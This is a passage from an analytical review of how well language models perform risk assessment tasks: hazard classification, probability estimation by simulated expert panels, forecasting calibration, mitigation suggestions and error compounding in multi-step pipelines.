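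The low score has at least two possible causes besides bad descriptions. One is that some of the experts' versions may contain facts that the models never received. In one published example, the experts' version describes a car on a downhill road, while the model wrote "straight", but the scenario as printed does not mention a slope. The model also left out the distance to the vehicle ahead, which it should have included because the scenario gave it.

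The judge may also be too strict. The researchers compared its marks on 180 outputs with those of certified engineers and found rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.95 on the four criteria. To check whether a Qwen judge favours its own family, they also had GPT-5.5 mark the outputs of two Qwen models, and found almost no difference in how well the two judges agreed with the engineers. But a rank correlation only measures whether two assessors order the outputs in the same way. A judge that gave every description one mark less than the engineers would still have a perfect correlation with them, so these results cannot show whether an engineer would also have given 1.8.

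The scores for safety goals need similar caution. In every run with both figures, the safety goal score is 2 to 10 percentage points above the ASIL accuracy. This close match suggests that the score mostly reflects whether the model got the class right, perhaps because a QM event needs no safety goal. It is a weaker measure of how well models write safety goals for events that do need one.

### How far the results apply

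The test covers a single malfunction, so it can't show whether controllability is easier or harder to judge for a failed windscreen wiper than for a car that accelerates by itself. It also includes no class D events, so we don't know how often models would miss the most dangerous ones.

The nine models were recent when the researchers tested them, but none came from Anthropic, and stronger models have appeared since. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to AFP, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters. These newer models may well do better, but their ratings would still depend on guesses about the torque and the driver's reaction time if nobody supplied those values. Before relying on a newer model, a car maker could run it on the SAFARI test set and check the false QM ratings first.

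### Too low for suppliers, too high for offenders

In car safety, models overrate some risks and underrate others, as the needless D and false QM ratings show. Studies in other fields have each found errors in a consistent direction, but that direction differs between studies.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) asked 50 volunteers and five models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1) to assess the security of an invented supplier. The supplier had answered 18 questions, one for each security control in a widely used list, and the volunteers and models rated the risk behind each answer from 0 to 10. The answers were mostly reassuring. For example, the supplier had inventoried about 98% of its hardware. The volunteers' ratings averaged 3.60 and the models' averaged 1.94.

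The paper's conclusion that models consistently underestimate cyber risk is too strong, because there is no correct answer to compare with and the people's own answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44. Only 21 of the 50 people worked in information security, and most of the others had general IT jobs. Senior staff and specialists averaged 3.87, while everyone else averaged 3.12. ChatGPT's average of 2.92 was not significantly below that of the less senior group (p = 0.32), although the paper's text claims a significant difference for every model. If the senior staff are right, their less senior colleagues also underestimate the risk.

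In a study of violent offenders, language models gave higher risk scores than human experts did. For *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, Farber (2025) wrote ten fictional case reports and had three criminologists and three models (the September 2024 versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini) rate the risk of violence from 1 to 5. The models' ratings averaged 3.4, compared with 2.8 for the criminologists. The lowest model average, 3.2, was higher than the highest criminologist average, 2.9.

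The models referred to past violence, drug use and mental disorders about twice as often as the criminologists did, who gave more weight to recent progress. In one case, a criminologist pointed to six months of better impulse control, while Claude treated the history of violence as a sign that it would recur. The models' recommendations accordingly favoured intensive treatment, while the criminologists' favoured a gradual return to the community.

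This was a small pilot study, and its numbers are not fully consistent. The published distribution puts 7.7% of the models' 30 ratings in the lowest class, which would be 2.3 ratings, and it gives an average of about 3.3 instead of 3.4. The criminologists had training in HCR-20, the professional guide the study was based on, while the models received only general instructions, not the manual. The offenders are fictional, so nobody can check who would have reoffended.

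### What could explain the difference?

The two results are compatible if models tend to take the written record at face value. A supplier's questionnaire is full of reassuring statements, which an experienced auditor discounts because suppliers want the contract. An offender's file is full of past offences, and an experienced criminologist asks what has changed since. In both cases the models' ratings were closer than the experts' to what the document emphasises. Researchers could test this hypothesis by giving models and experts a supplier questionnaire with alarming answers and a nearly clean offender file. If the hypothesis is right, the models' errors should reverse direction.

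The instructions also affect how models classify risks. When the same models rated the same events in the SAFARI test, asking them to write out their reasoning almost tripled the share of serious events they put in QM. The direction of a model's error can therefore change with the prompt, so a company that measures it with one prompt has to measure it again when it changes the prompt.

The scale may explain part of the gap for the supplier. The instructions defined 0 as low risk and 10 as high risk but didn't define the scores in between. A person might give a well-run supplier a 3 because no company is completely secure, while a model might give it a 1 and mean much the same thing.

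Unal and Celiktas (2026), in *Automating Cyber Risk Assessment With Public LLMs*, removed most of this freedom and found much closer agreement. In their scheme, the model chooses one of several defined options for each of 31 parameters, such as whether a patch is available and how sensitive the industry is. Ordinary software then calculates a score from 0 to 10, using weights from a survey of 101 security professionals. In November 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated 15 scenarios, and ten senior analysts rated the same scenarios with the same scheme. The models' scores differed from the analysts' median by 0.60 and 0.66 points on average, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.94.

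Some of this agreement came from the scheme itself, because everyone chose from the same options and the same formula calculated the results from their choices. That is a reason to use such a scheme, but it makes the agreement weaker evidence that the models judge risk as experts do. Several scenarios were famous attacks, including those on SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, and the models' training data probably described the damage. The scenarios also ranged from a disconnected computer used for kitchen menus to a gateway in a power grid. Correlations are usually high when cases differ this much, even if an assessor can't tell similar risks apart.

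Even here, the models erred in different directions. The instructions told both to choose the more severe option when in doubt. Unsurprisingly, Gemini's scores averaged 0.56 points above the analysts', but GPT-4o's averaged 0.15 points below.

The close agreement also depended on the kind of case. The researchers had given the models explicit rules for special situations, such as a computer without a network connection. Without these rules, the models' scores were closer to the analysts' on the 15 scenarios, with average differences of 0.40 and 0.49. But in additional tests without the rules, the models gave a score of about 8.6 to a disconnected backup server locked in a vault, and a similar score to a false alarm from a scanner. With the rules, the scores for these two cases fell to between 3.6 and 5.4. A model can therefore agree well with experts on ordinary cases and still fail to account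 for a fact that makes a vulnerability nearly harmless.

### The same average in a different order

Organisations use risk scores in two ways. They compare each score with a threshold to decide whether to act, and they sort the risks to decide what to do first. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose experts and two models score four risks of the hospital chatbot from 0 to 10, and the hospital acts on everything from 5 upwards (all numbers are invented):

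| Risk | Experts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult dose for a child | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Missed drug interaction | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Leaked prescriptions | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong opening hours | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Model B's scores have the same average as the experts' scores but rank the risks in the opposite order, so the hospital would start with the opening hours. Model A ranks the risks correctly, but its scores are two points too low, so the hospital would ignore the drug interactions. Adding two points to each of Model A's scores would correct this, but adding the same number to every score can't fix Model B because the order would stay the same.

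The supplier study has a milder version of the same problem. Pinto and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between people's average scores and the models' average scores, and they conclude that models follow the human trend at a lower level. Their correlation compares the scores themselves, so a few extreme scores can raise it. If we compare the ranks of the 18 items instead, the correlation falls to about 0.67.

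Most of that agreement comes from the top of the list. People and models chose the same five items as the riskiest, though in a different order. These included the software inventory, which covered only 85% of the supplier's programs, and the security training, which took place once a year. For the other 13 items, the rank correlation is only about 0.15. People ranked the hardware inventory, which had 98% coverage, joint sixth, while the models ranked it seventeenth. Presumably the people were concerned about what was in the missing 2%. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because the people's averages for these 13 items all lie between 2.9 and 3.7.

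Adding 1.66 points to every model score would close the average gap between people and models, but it would make the security training score less accurate. The models' average for that item would rise from 3.52, which is 0.3 points below the people's average, to 5.18, which is 1.4 points above it. For the hardware inventory, the models' average would rise from 1.18 to 2.84, which is still 0.9 points below the people's.

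A company that wants to use a model's scores can check for this with its own past assessments. It needs expert scores for the individual risks, because an average would hide the items that moved up or down the list. It should also count the risks that the experts placed above the threshold but the model placed below it. The models in the supplier study would have been good enough for a shortlist of the five most urgent items, but they ordered the rest little better than chance.

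## Can models stand in for experts who estimate probabilities?

When language models estimate the probability that one step of an attack succeeds, their answers are close to those of human experts. Models and experts agree much less on open-ended quantities, such as how many attacks criminals will launch in a year, and an error in these distorts the total risk estimate just as much as an error in a probability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison, as part of estimating in dollars how much AI adds to the harm from cybercrime. Unlike an ASIL or an FMEA score, a dollar figure lets an organisation compare a risk with the cost of reducing it.

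### From a scenario to a distribution of harm

Murray and colleagues start with nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a general method. They split the harm in each scenario into four factors:

expected annual damage = attacker groups × attacks per group per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

One scenario is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal and lock a company's files and demand money. Using published reports and case studies, the researchers estimated that attackers working without AI would cause about $102 million in damage a year (10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million). The probability that an attack succeeds, 0.064, is itself the product of the probabilities for each step, because the attackers have to complete every one.

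Experts then estimate how each factor would change if the attackers used AI. The researchers describe the AI's ability by the hardest task it can solve in one of two security benchmarks. An expert reads the task, assumes that the AI can solve it and every easier one, and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The ransomware scenario has ten factors (six probabilities and four quantities) and five tasks for each, so every expert makes 50 estimates per round.

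The rounds follow a version of the Delphi process, in which experts estimate separately, learn what the others think and why, and then estimate again. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. Between the two rounds, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) led the experts in an online discussion of their disagreements.

Finally, a simulation combines the estimates. The software turns each expert's ranges into probability distributions. It then picks an expert at random, draws one value per factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of annual damage. Using one expert per draw matters because someone who expects many attackers may also expect many attacks, and mixing experts would lose that correlation.

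The human panel covered only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used estimates from five experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with a different background in security. The simulated experts gave only one round of estimates because a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

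Models are appealing as stand-ins because they save time and money. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round Delphi study with people usually takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware exercise with GPT-5.1 in 11 minutes for about $11.

### How close the simulated experts came

Murray and colleagues also gave the simulated experts the human panel's scenario. The models' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%.

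The comparison does not make clear whether "within 6%" means percentage points or a share of the human estimate. For a step that humans put at 0.60, six percentage points lower is 0.54, while 6% lower is 0.564. The difference matters because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied. If an attack has five steps at 0.60 and the model is too low by this much on all of them, its probability for the whole attack is 41% below the human estimate on the first reading and 27% below on the second, both much larger gaps than 6%.

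The simulated experts were also less consistent, on average, than the human ones in how they expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues tested the coherence of the estimates, rather than their accuracy, by checking whether experts whose best guess was far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as people who know they hold an unusual view arguably should. Among the humans, this correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some of them hardly did this.

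The humans' estimate of total risk rose steadily with the difficulty of the benchmark task, while the models' estimate sometimes fell. A fall is inconsistent with the instructions, which imply that an AI that can solve the harder task can also solve the easier one. The researchers suggest that the model may have reacted to how relevant each task looked, or that the humans gave rising estimates because they saw all the tasks together. Lorenz and Fritz provide some support for the second explanation. They reran an older study on malware and let each simulated expert see its earlier answers, and both the models' and the humans' estimates rose with difficulty. However, they used different models, so seeing the earlier answers may not be the reason.

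### How small errors become large ones

Errors in multiplied factors compound. This table takes the ransomware baseline and makes every factor 20% too low or 20% too high:

| Factor | 20% too low | Baseline | 20% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker groups | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Attacks per group per year | 160 | 200 | 240 |
| Probability of success | 0.051 | 0.064 | 0.077 |
| Damage per success | $0.64m | $0.8m | $0.96m |
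| Expected annual damage | $42m | $102m | $212m |

So two estimators who are each within 20% of the truth on every factor can reach totals that differ by a factor of five. If two factors are too low and two too high, the errors nearly cancel and the total is $94 million. A single model's errors are less likely to cancel if it tends to give cautious estimates for every factor.

Larger errors soon make the total useless. Multiplying two quantities that are each 70% too low makes the total about eleven times too low. It is therefore unsurprising that the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the models', even though the panel and the models agreed closely on probabilities.

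Another model might have erred in the other direction. Lorenz and Fritz gave the same questions to panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. These are the final medians for an AI that can solve the hardest task, with their products added:

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
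| Attacks per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two models' estimates differ by a factor of 19 before anyone has estimated the damage. The written reasons don't explain the gap, because the same limits, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, appear in both panels' reasons. The estimates differ in how far AI would raise the numbers before those limits applied.

Ranges that are too narrow can also lower the total, even when the best guess is right. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with this mean:

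mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

In an invented example, the most likely number of attacker groups is 10 and the range is 5 to 60, which gives a mean of 17.5. If a model keeps the 10 but gives a range of 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10. Something like this happened in the scenarios for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, where the estimated risk was lower with the AI of 2025 than with no AI. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would cause attackers some friction, but they also replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. A reader who saw only the totals could conclude that AI makes espionage less dangerous, when part of the drop comes from the shape of the ranges. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

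### Five personas, one model

The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did. Murray and colleagues caution that the agreement could be genuine or could mean that the personas were too similar to produce different opinions.

Lorenz and Fritz's results favour the second explanation, although Fritz also co-authored the first study, so the two are not fully independent. In the first round of the ransomware exercise, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas had seen a summary of each other's answers, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. In the older malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's average by 2 to 3 points, whereas two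 panels of human experts had differed by 16.6.

Telling a model that it is a compliance officer evidently changes its vocabulary more than its estimates. Five personas on one model are closer to one expert asked five times than to a panel of five experts, and their agreement is a poor measure of how certain the answer is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking instead at the spread of estimates in the first round and at the disagreement between models.

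Even two models can make the same mistake. The worksheet for one question gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and their average payment ($550,000). The researchers wanted the amount paid by those who pay, but in both panels, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The humans all understood the question as intended.

The feedback round then made the Claude panel worse. The one persona that had interpreted the question as intended first answered $575,000. When told that it was an outlier, it cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it should "moderate downward". The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had factored the probability of payment into their estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten personas gave initial estimates between $550,000 and $580,000.

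An auditor reading the Claude panel's written justifications might have missed this error, since they mention only modest increases. The multiplication appears only in the model's reasoning traces, the text it produces before answering. Comparing each starting value with the worksheet would have been an easier way to catch it.

### Are models well calibrated?

Calibration is a more direct measure of accuracy than agreement with experts. It means that events an assessor rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Lorenz and Fritz tested this on three security benchmarks. They hid the success rate of one AI agent, showed a panel the other agents' results, and asked for the missing number. The two leading models were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Always guessing the average of the other agents gave an average error of 12 to 20 points.

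That is a good result, but the task is much easier than estimating a new risk because the panel saw the scores of similar agents. On one benchmark, the largest error occurred when the hidden agent was better than every agent shown. Estimating how much a future AI will help criminals always requires that kind of extrapolation. The panels' plausible ranges were also too narrow to rely on, since they contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

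Forecasting tournaments test models on real events, usually with the Brier score. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites results from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions, on which leading models of 2024 scored between 0.122 and 0.136. The general public scored 0.121 and superforecasters 0.096.

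Later results are mixed. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Alur, Stadie and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater report that their own system, which searches the news and statistically corrects the model's forecasts, matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. On harder questions from prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 market questions, where lower is better and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. It cites scores of 0.15 to 0.20 for superforecasters on similar questions. Scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable, so the 0.227 doesn't mean that models have become worse since 2024.

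Less evidence exists on how well simulated panels forecast. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found that a model-based Delphi process was better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus, but only on a subset of questions the researchers selected.

### Harms that almost never happen

A good forecasting record is weak evidence that a model can accurately estimate the probability of rare harms. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity was a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. If that estimate is right and a model's estimate is 3%, the expected Brier score is 0.0030 for the experts and 0.0037 for the model, so a tenfold error worsens the score by only 0.0007. The gap between superforecasters and the public on ForecastBench was about 35 times as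 large.

Waiting for outcomes doesn't help much either. If the probability is 0.3% a year, the chance of a century without such an epidemic is 74%, and at 3% a year it is 5%. Telling the two estimates apart with any confidence would therefore take about a hundred years of stable conditions. Many of the quantities in a risk model are also conditional on an AI that doesn't exist yet, so they can't be checked against outcomes.

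Some critics conclude that nobody should put numbers on such risks. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction through AI is too unlike any past event for past frequencies to indicate its odds. Ransomware is different because there are years of records on attacks and payments. But the objection still applies to the effect of future AI on those figures, which the experts, human or simulated, had to estimate. Krys, one of Murray's co-authors, reports that some experts found the benchmark task irrelevant to the step they had to estimate.

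A model's agreement with a human panel doesn't show that its estimates are accurate, because the panel can be wrong. Most participants in the biosecurity study expected AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments only after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

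*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants saw simulated experts as a possible replacement for or supplement to human experts, provided that the simulated experts work within a structured process. The evidence better supports using them as a supplement. A company could use several models to estimate the probabilities for which it has a baseline, and reserve its experts' time for the quantities on which the models disagree. It can also test the models on factors whose outcomes can be observed later, for instance by asking them now what share of ransomware victims will pay next year.

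## Are the suggested mitigations any good?

Experts find most of the mitigations that language models suggest relevant, but complain that many are too general and some are impractical. There is very little evidence on whether the suggested measures work.

A useful mitigation has to be relevant to the risk, specific to the system, feasible and effective. Suppose a model suggests measures against the risk that a hospital chatbot gives a parent an adult dose for a child. "Encrypt the medication records" is not relevant to this risk. "Use high-quality data" is relevant but not specific, because a developer would not know what to change. "Have the pharmacist approve every answer" is specific but not feasible, because the pharmacist is available only during office hours and parents may use the chatbot at night. "State that all doses are for adults" is relevant, specific and feasible, but the hospital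 doesn't know whether it would be effective, because parents may not read the notice.

### Hammers, window blinds and fire extinguishers

Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025) report the broadest test of mitigations in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* In November 2023, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 about six products with a history of safety recalls: fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry erase boards and bath toys. For each product, they asked for the failure modes, an FMEA table, mitigations, and guidance for designers, users and regulators. They kept the first answer to every prompt.

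Thirteen product safety experts rated the answers as poor, fair, good, very good or excellent (1 to 5). They completed 24 assessments, none of them for bath toys.

| What the experts rated | Average | Rated good or better |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes, completeness | 3.38 | 79% |
| Failure modes, accuracy | 3.25 | 71% |
| FMEA, severity scores | 2.58 | 46% |
| FMEA, likelihood scores | 2.35 | 30% |
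| FMEA, detection scores | 2.30 | 35% |
| Mitigations, completeness | 3.13 | 71% |
| Mitigations, accuracy and relevance | 3.25 | 71% |
| Guidance for designers | 2.71 | 54% |
| Guidance for users | 3.13 | 67% |
| Guidance for regulators | 2.46 | 42% |

The mitigations did about as well as the failure modes and much better than the FMEA scores. But 71% is only 11 points above what an expert would reach by ticking boxes at random, because three of the five options count as good or better. Only 46% of the assessments rated the mitigations very good or excellent. The assessments were also unevenly spread, with seven on dry erase boards and only two on window blinds, whose cords have strangled hundreds of children since the 1970s.

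In the survey, experts rated whether the mitigations were complete and relevant. They raised specificity and feasibility only in their comments, which were harsher than the ratings. One expert wrote that the guidance for hammers would make as much sense for a steak, a car or an aeroplane. Another quoted the advice to "design the electrical system with built-in safety features", which any competent designer already follows. ChatGPT also didn't mention the safety standards for the products. When the researchers asked about them, it cited two or three relevant clauses, although dozens typically apply.

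The impractical suggestions included built-in eye protection on a hammer and a fire extinguisher wherever people use dry erase markers. A reviewer can easily spot and delete these. A more worrying suggestion was to repair a leaking fire extinguisher with generic seals from a hardware store. This is relevant, specific and cheap, so a reviewer without specialist knowledge might well approve it. One of the experts said it is unsafe because the extinguisher needs a new pressure vessel or a valve made for that model.

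Common techniques for improving prompts did not remove these weaknesses, but a newer model was more specific. Collier and colleagues also gave the original prompts to ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, and checked which of 36 kinds of mitigation each model suggested. ChatGPT 3.5 suggested 22, with some concrete examples for 13 of them. ChatGPT 4 and Copilot each suggested 32, with examples for 30. Perplexity suggested only 16, partly because it often described how a team could look for mitigations instead of naming any. None of the models specified exact materials, measurements or designs. The researchers classified the answers themselves, so the comparison doesn't show whether the experts would have rated ChatGPT 4 higher.

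### Remove the hazard, guard against it, or warn people

Safety engineers rank mitigations in what they call the safety hierarchy. They first try to remove the hazard by changing the design. If they can't, they add a guard that protects people from it. Warnings and training come last.

Measures lower in the hierarchy tend to be less reliable because they depend more on what people do. A cordless window blind, for example, has no cord in which a child could be caught. A guard, such as a device that holds the cord taut, protects the child only if somebody has installed it properly. A warning label helps only if the parents read it and still remember it when they move the cot.

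Collier and colleagues provide some rare evidence on where a model's suggestions fall in this order. Two of them independently sorted ChatGPT 3.5's 114 mitigations into three levels, with good agreement (Cohen's kappa 0.75), and a third settled the differences:

| Level | Mitigations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | 63 | 55% |
| Guard against it | 17 | 15% |
| Warn or train people | 34 | 30% |

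More than half of the suggestions were of the preferred kind, which is encouraging. The type of product may explain the small number of guards, since it is hard to put a guard on a tool such as a hammer.

The figures may still overstate the quality of the model's suggestions. The researchers counted protective equipment such as goggles as a guard, although they describe it as belonging on the lowest level of the hierarchy, with warnings. A suggestion's level also doesn't measure its quality, because a vague call for a safer design could count as removing the hazard. And the totals don't show how the suggestions were distributed across hazards. A model could propose five design changes for the slats of a blind and only a warning label for the cord. One expert complained that ChatGPT made users responsible for sharp edges that the manufacturer should have prevented.

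A team can check the distribution by asking the model for one measure at each level for every hazard. If the model offers only a warning, the team can ask why a design change is impossible and have an engineer check the answer. For children's doses, the hospital could stop the chatbot from stating doses, block a dose until the user has entered the patient's age, or add the notice about adult doses. The team would struggle to compare these options if the model had suggested only the notice.

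### Were the models "more actionable" than the experts?

An older study seems to show that models give much more useful advice than people. *Beyond Words* (Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues, 2024) used scenarios from an Italian security company's past risk analyses. In one, the company's own programmers had built a login system and released it without testing it. Two human experts and several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 analysed 357 test samples, and three more experienced experts reviewed the results.

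| Assessor | Accuracy | Precision | Share rated actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, trained further on the company's analyses | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, unmodified | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with document search | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

The human experts were the most accurate but took about three hours on average, compared with 14 minutes for the models. The paper concludes that models are quicker and "more actionable".

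The reviewers marked each analysis as actionable or not, depending on whether a reader could understand the threat and do something about it. None of the two security professionals' analyses passed, probably because of the format of their answers rather than a lack of skill. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also scored zero, and it was trained on finished analyses that the company's clients had accepted. The published example of such an analysis lists the names and codes of threats and vulnerabilities but no remedies. The unmodified models presumably wrote out explanations and advice, which are easier to act on. If so, the company could make its experts' analyses more actionable by adding a column for remedies to the form.

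An answer can also be actionable and wrong. About half of the threats the unmodified models reported were false alarms. If the accuracy and actionability figures cover the same answers, at least three in ten were both wrong and actionable. A company that followed them would spend money on countermeasures it didn't need. The reviewers did not separately judge whether any countermeasure was feasible or would work.

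### Matching threats to standard controls

Security teams often choose mitigations from a catalogue such as the US standards institute's NIST 800-53, which gives each security control a code. SC-8, for example, covers the confidentiality and integrity of data in transit. In *ThreatModeling-LLM*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could identify the threats to a banking system from its description and select the right codes.

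The existing tools the researchers tested, including plain ChatGPT, had precision below 0.6 and recall below 0.3, so they missed more than 70% of the controls on the reference list. The researchers then improved the prompt and trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 40 example systems. It reached 0.73 on both measures.

The improvement is large, but the test had only ten cases and favoured the trained model. That model had learnt from examples that the researchers produced in the same way as the test cases. A GPT model drafted the reference mitigations and codes before security and banking experts checked them, so the experts may have deferred to the draft.

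A code also shows only that a mitigation is relevant. A developer given SC-8 still has to find out which of the bank's connections lack encryption, whether an old cash machine can support it, and whether it would stop the attack. The study compared the wording of the answers with the reference as well, but similar wording was a poor guide to quality. An earlier version of the Llama model scored 0.944 out of 1 for similarity of wording, although only about half of its codes were correct. The HAZOP worksheets described earlier had the same problem.

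### What security analysts accepted

More recent models do well when analysts judge their suggestions directly. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 30 tasks in threat hunting (finding and responding to attacks on a network), from identifying malware to recommending a response. Three security analysts accepted or rejected the output of five models. The last column of this table gives an automatic score for the tool suggestions, which counts a success if a correct tool is among the top ten.

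| Model | Response plans accepted | Security tools accepted | Security advisories accepted | Correct tool in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93.4% | 84.6% | 91.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 88.4% | 78.5% | 87.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.1% | 61.2% | 77.8% | 83.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.3% | 66.9% | 74.2% | 82.1% |
| Lily-Cybersecurity-7B | 79.2% | 71.4% | 77.5% | 69.1% |

For four of the five models, the analysts accepted the suggested tools at rates 14 to 22 percentage points below the automatic score. This may be partly because the automatic score allows nine wrong suggestions for every right one, whereas an analyst has to decide whether the answer is usable.

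The benchmark also shows a way to make suggestions more specific. When GPT-5.1 only reasoned step by step about a LockBit ransomware attack, it gave generic advice such as isolating the affected machines and checking the backups. Meng and colleagues then had it follow a fixed workflow that included a search for current security advisories, and it recommended offline backups and measures against double extortion, in which criminals both lock the data and threaten to publish it. The researchers chose this example to promote their workflow, but their broader results also favor the workflow. GPT-5.1 scored 92.7% on recommending response plans with the full workflow and 61.9% without the document search.

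Analysts accept or reject each plan based on its relevance, specificity and feasibility together, so a rejection doesn't show which of these was lacking. Acceptance also doesn't prove that a plan works, because nobody carried out the accepted plans during a real attack.

### Can a model tell whether a mitigation works?

Narayanan and Vishwakarma (2024), in *GUARD-D-LLM*, describe a tool that uses 30 agents to look for different risks in an application built on a language model, and then suggests measures against them. They acknowledge that the tool can't evaluate whether a measure reduces the risk, because language models have no mechanism for doing so.

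The objection is convincing for a model that only reads and writes text. Such a model has to predict the effect of a measure, and early models were bad at this even in simple cases. Collier and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 how tall a 150 cm person would be while standing on a 3 cm tall strawberry. Its answer, 153 cm, did not account for the strawberry being crushed. Current models would probably get this right, but predicting whether a new seal will hold for ten years is much harder. A human expert can't be certain either, though she may know how similar seals have aged.

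The objection is weaker if the pipeline can test the measure. This is fairly easy in software because a program can apply a change and run the system again. Of these studies, the threat-hunting benchmark comes closest to measuring effectiveness. It runs automated tests on code after a patch, which is a change meant to close a security hole, and GPT-5.1 had a pass rate of 88.7% with the full workflow.

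Even so, a pass rate can combine tests that check different things. Suppose nine of a patch's ten tests check that the program still runs, and one checks that the attack no longer works. A patch that doesn't stop the attack could still pass 90% of the tests. A company that uses such tests should therefore report separately how many patches stopped the attack.

The hospital could test a guardrail for its chatbot in the same way. Suppose it runs 1,000 conversations about sick children and the chatbot gives an adult dose in 40 of them. It then adds a filter that blocks any dose until the user has entered the patient's age, and repeats the conversations. If the number falls to zero, the filter helps. The hospital should also test the filter on ordinary questions from adults, because a filter that blocked every answer would pass the first test.

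Zero failures in 1,000 conversations still doesn't mean that the risk is gone. If the conversations are independent and representative, a common rule of thumb gives an upper limit for the true failure rate, with 95% confidence:

upper limit = 3 / number of tests without a failure

For 1,000 conversations, this is 0.3%. To show that the rate is below one in 50,000, the hospital would need about 150,000 conversations without a failure. The conversations also have to resemble real ones. If a language model writes them and always mentions the child in the first sentence, the test won't show what happens when a parent mentions the child only at the end.

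Automatic tests also work better for some mitigations than for others. A pipeline can test a filter overnight, but the hospital has to watch real parents use the chatbot to test a warning, and a manufacturer has to build a new extinguisher valve before testing it under pressure. A pipeline that ranked mitigations by their test results could favour filters because it has numbers for them. The hospital might then never seriously consider having the pharmacist answer all questions about children.

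## What goes wrong when the steps are chained?

A pipeline can lose most of the real risks even if each step works fairly well, because a risk that drops out at one step rarely comes back at a later one. Running the pipeline several times recovers risks that a model finds only sometimes, but not those it never finds.

### Four decent steps, one poor result

Suppose a model finds a real risk of the hospital chatbot with probability 0.7. The risk then has a 0.95 chance of surviving when the pipeline merges several lists, a 0.8 chance of ranking above the cut-off, and a 0.7 chance of getting a workable mitigation. (All four numbers are illustrative.) The chance that it gets through the whole chain is:

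0.7 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.37

So 63 of 100 such risks end up without a workable mitigation, although no single step loses more than 30% of the risks it receives. Perfect ranking and perfect mitigations would raise the number with a workable mitigation from 37 to only 67, because the earlier steps would already have lost the other third.

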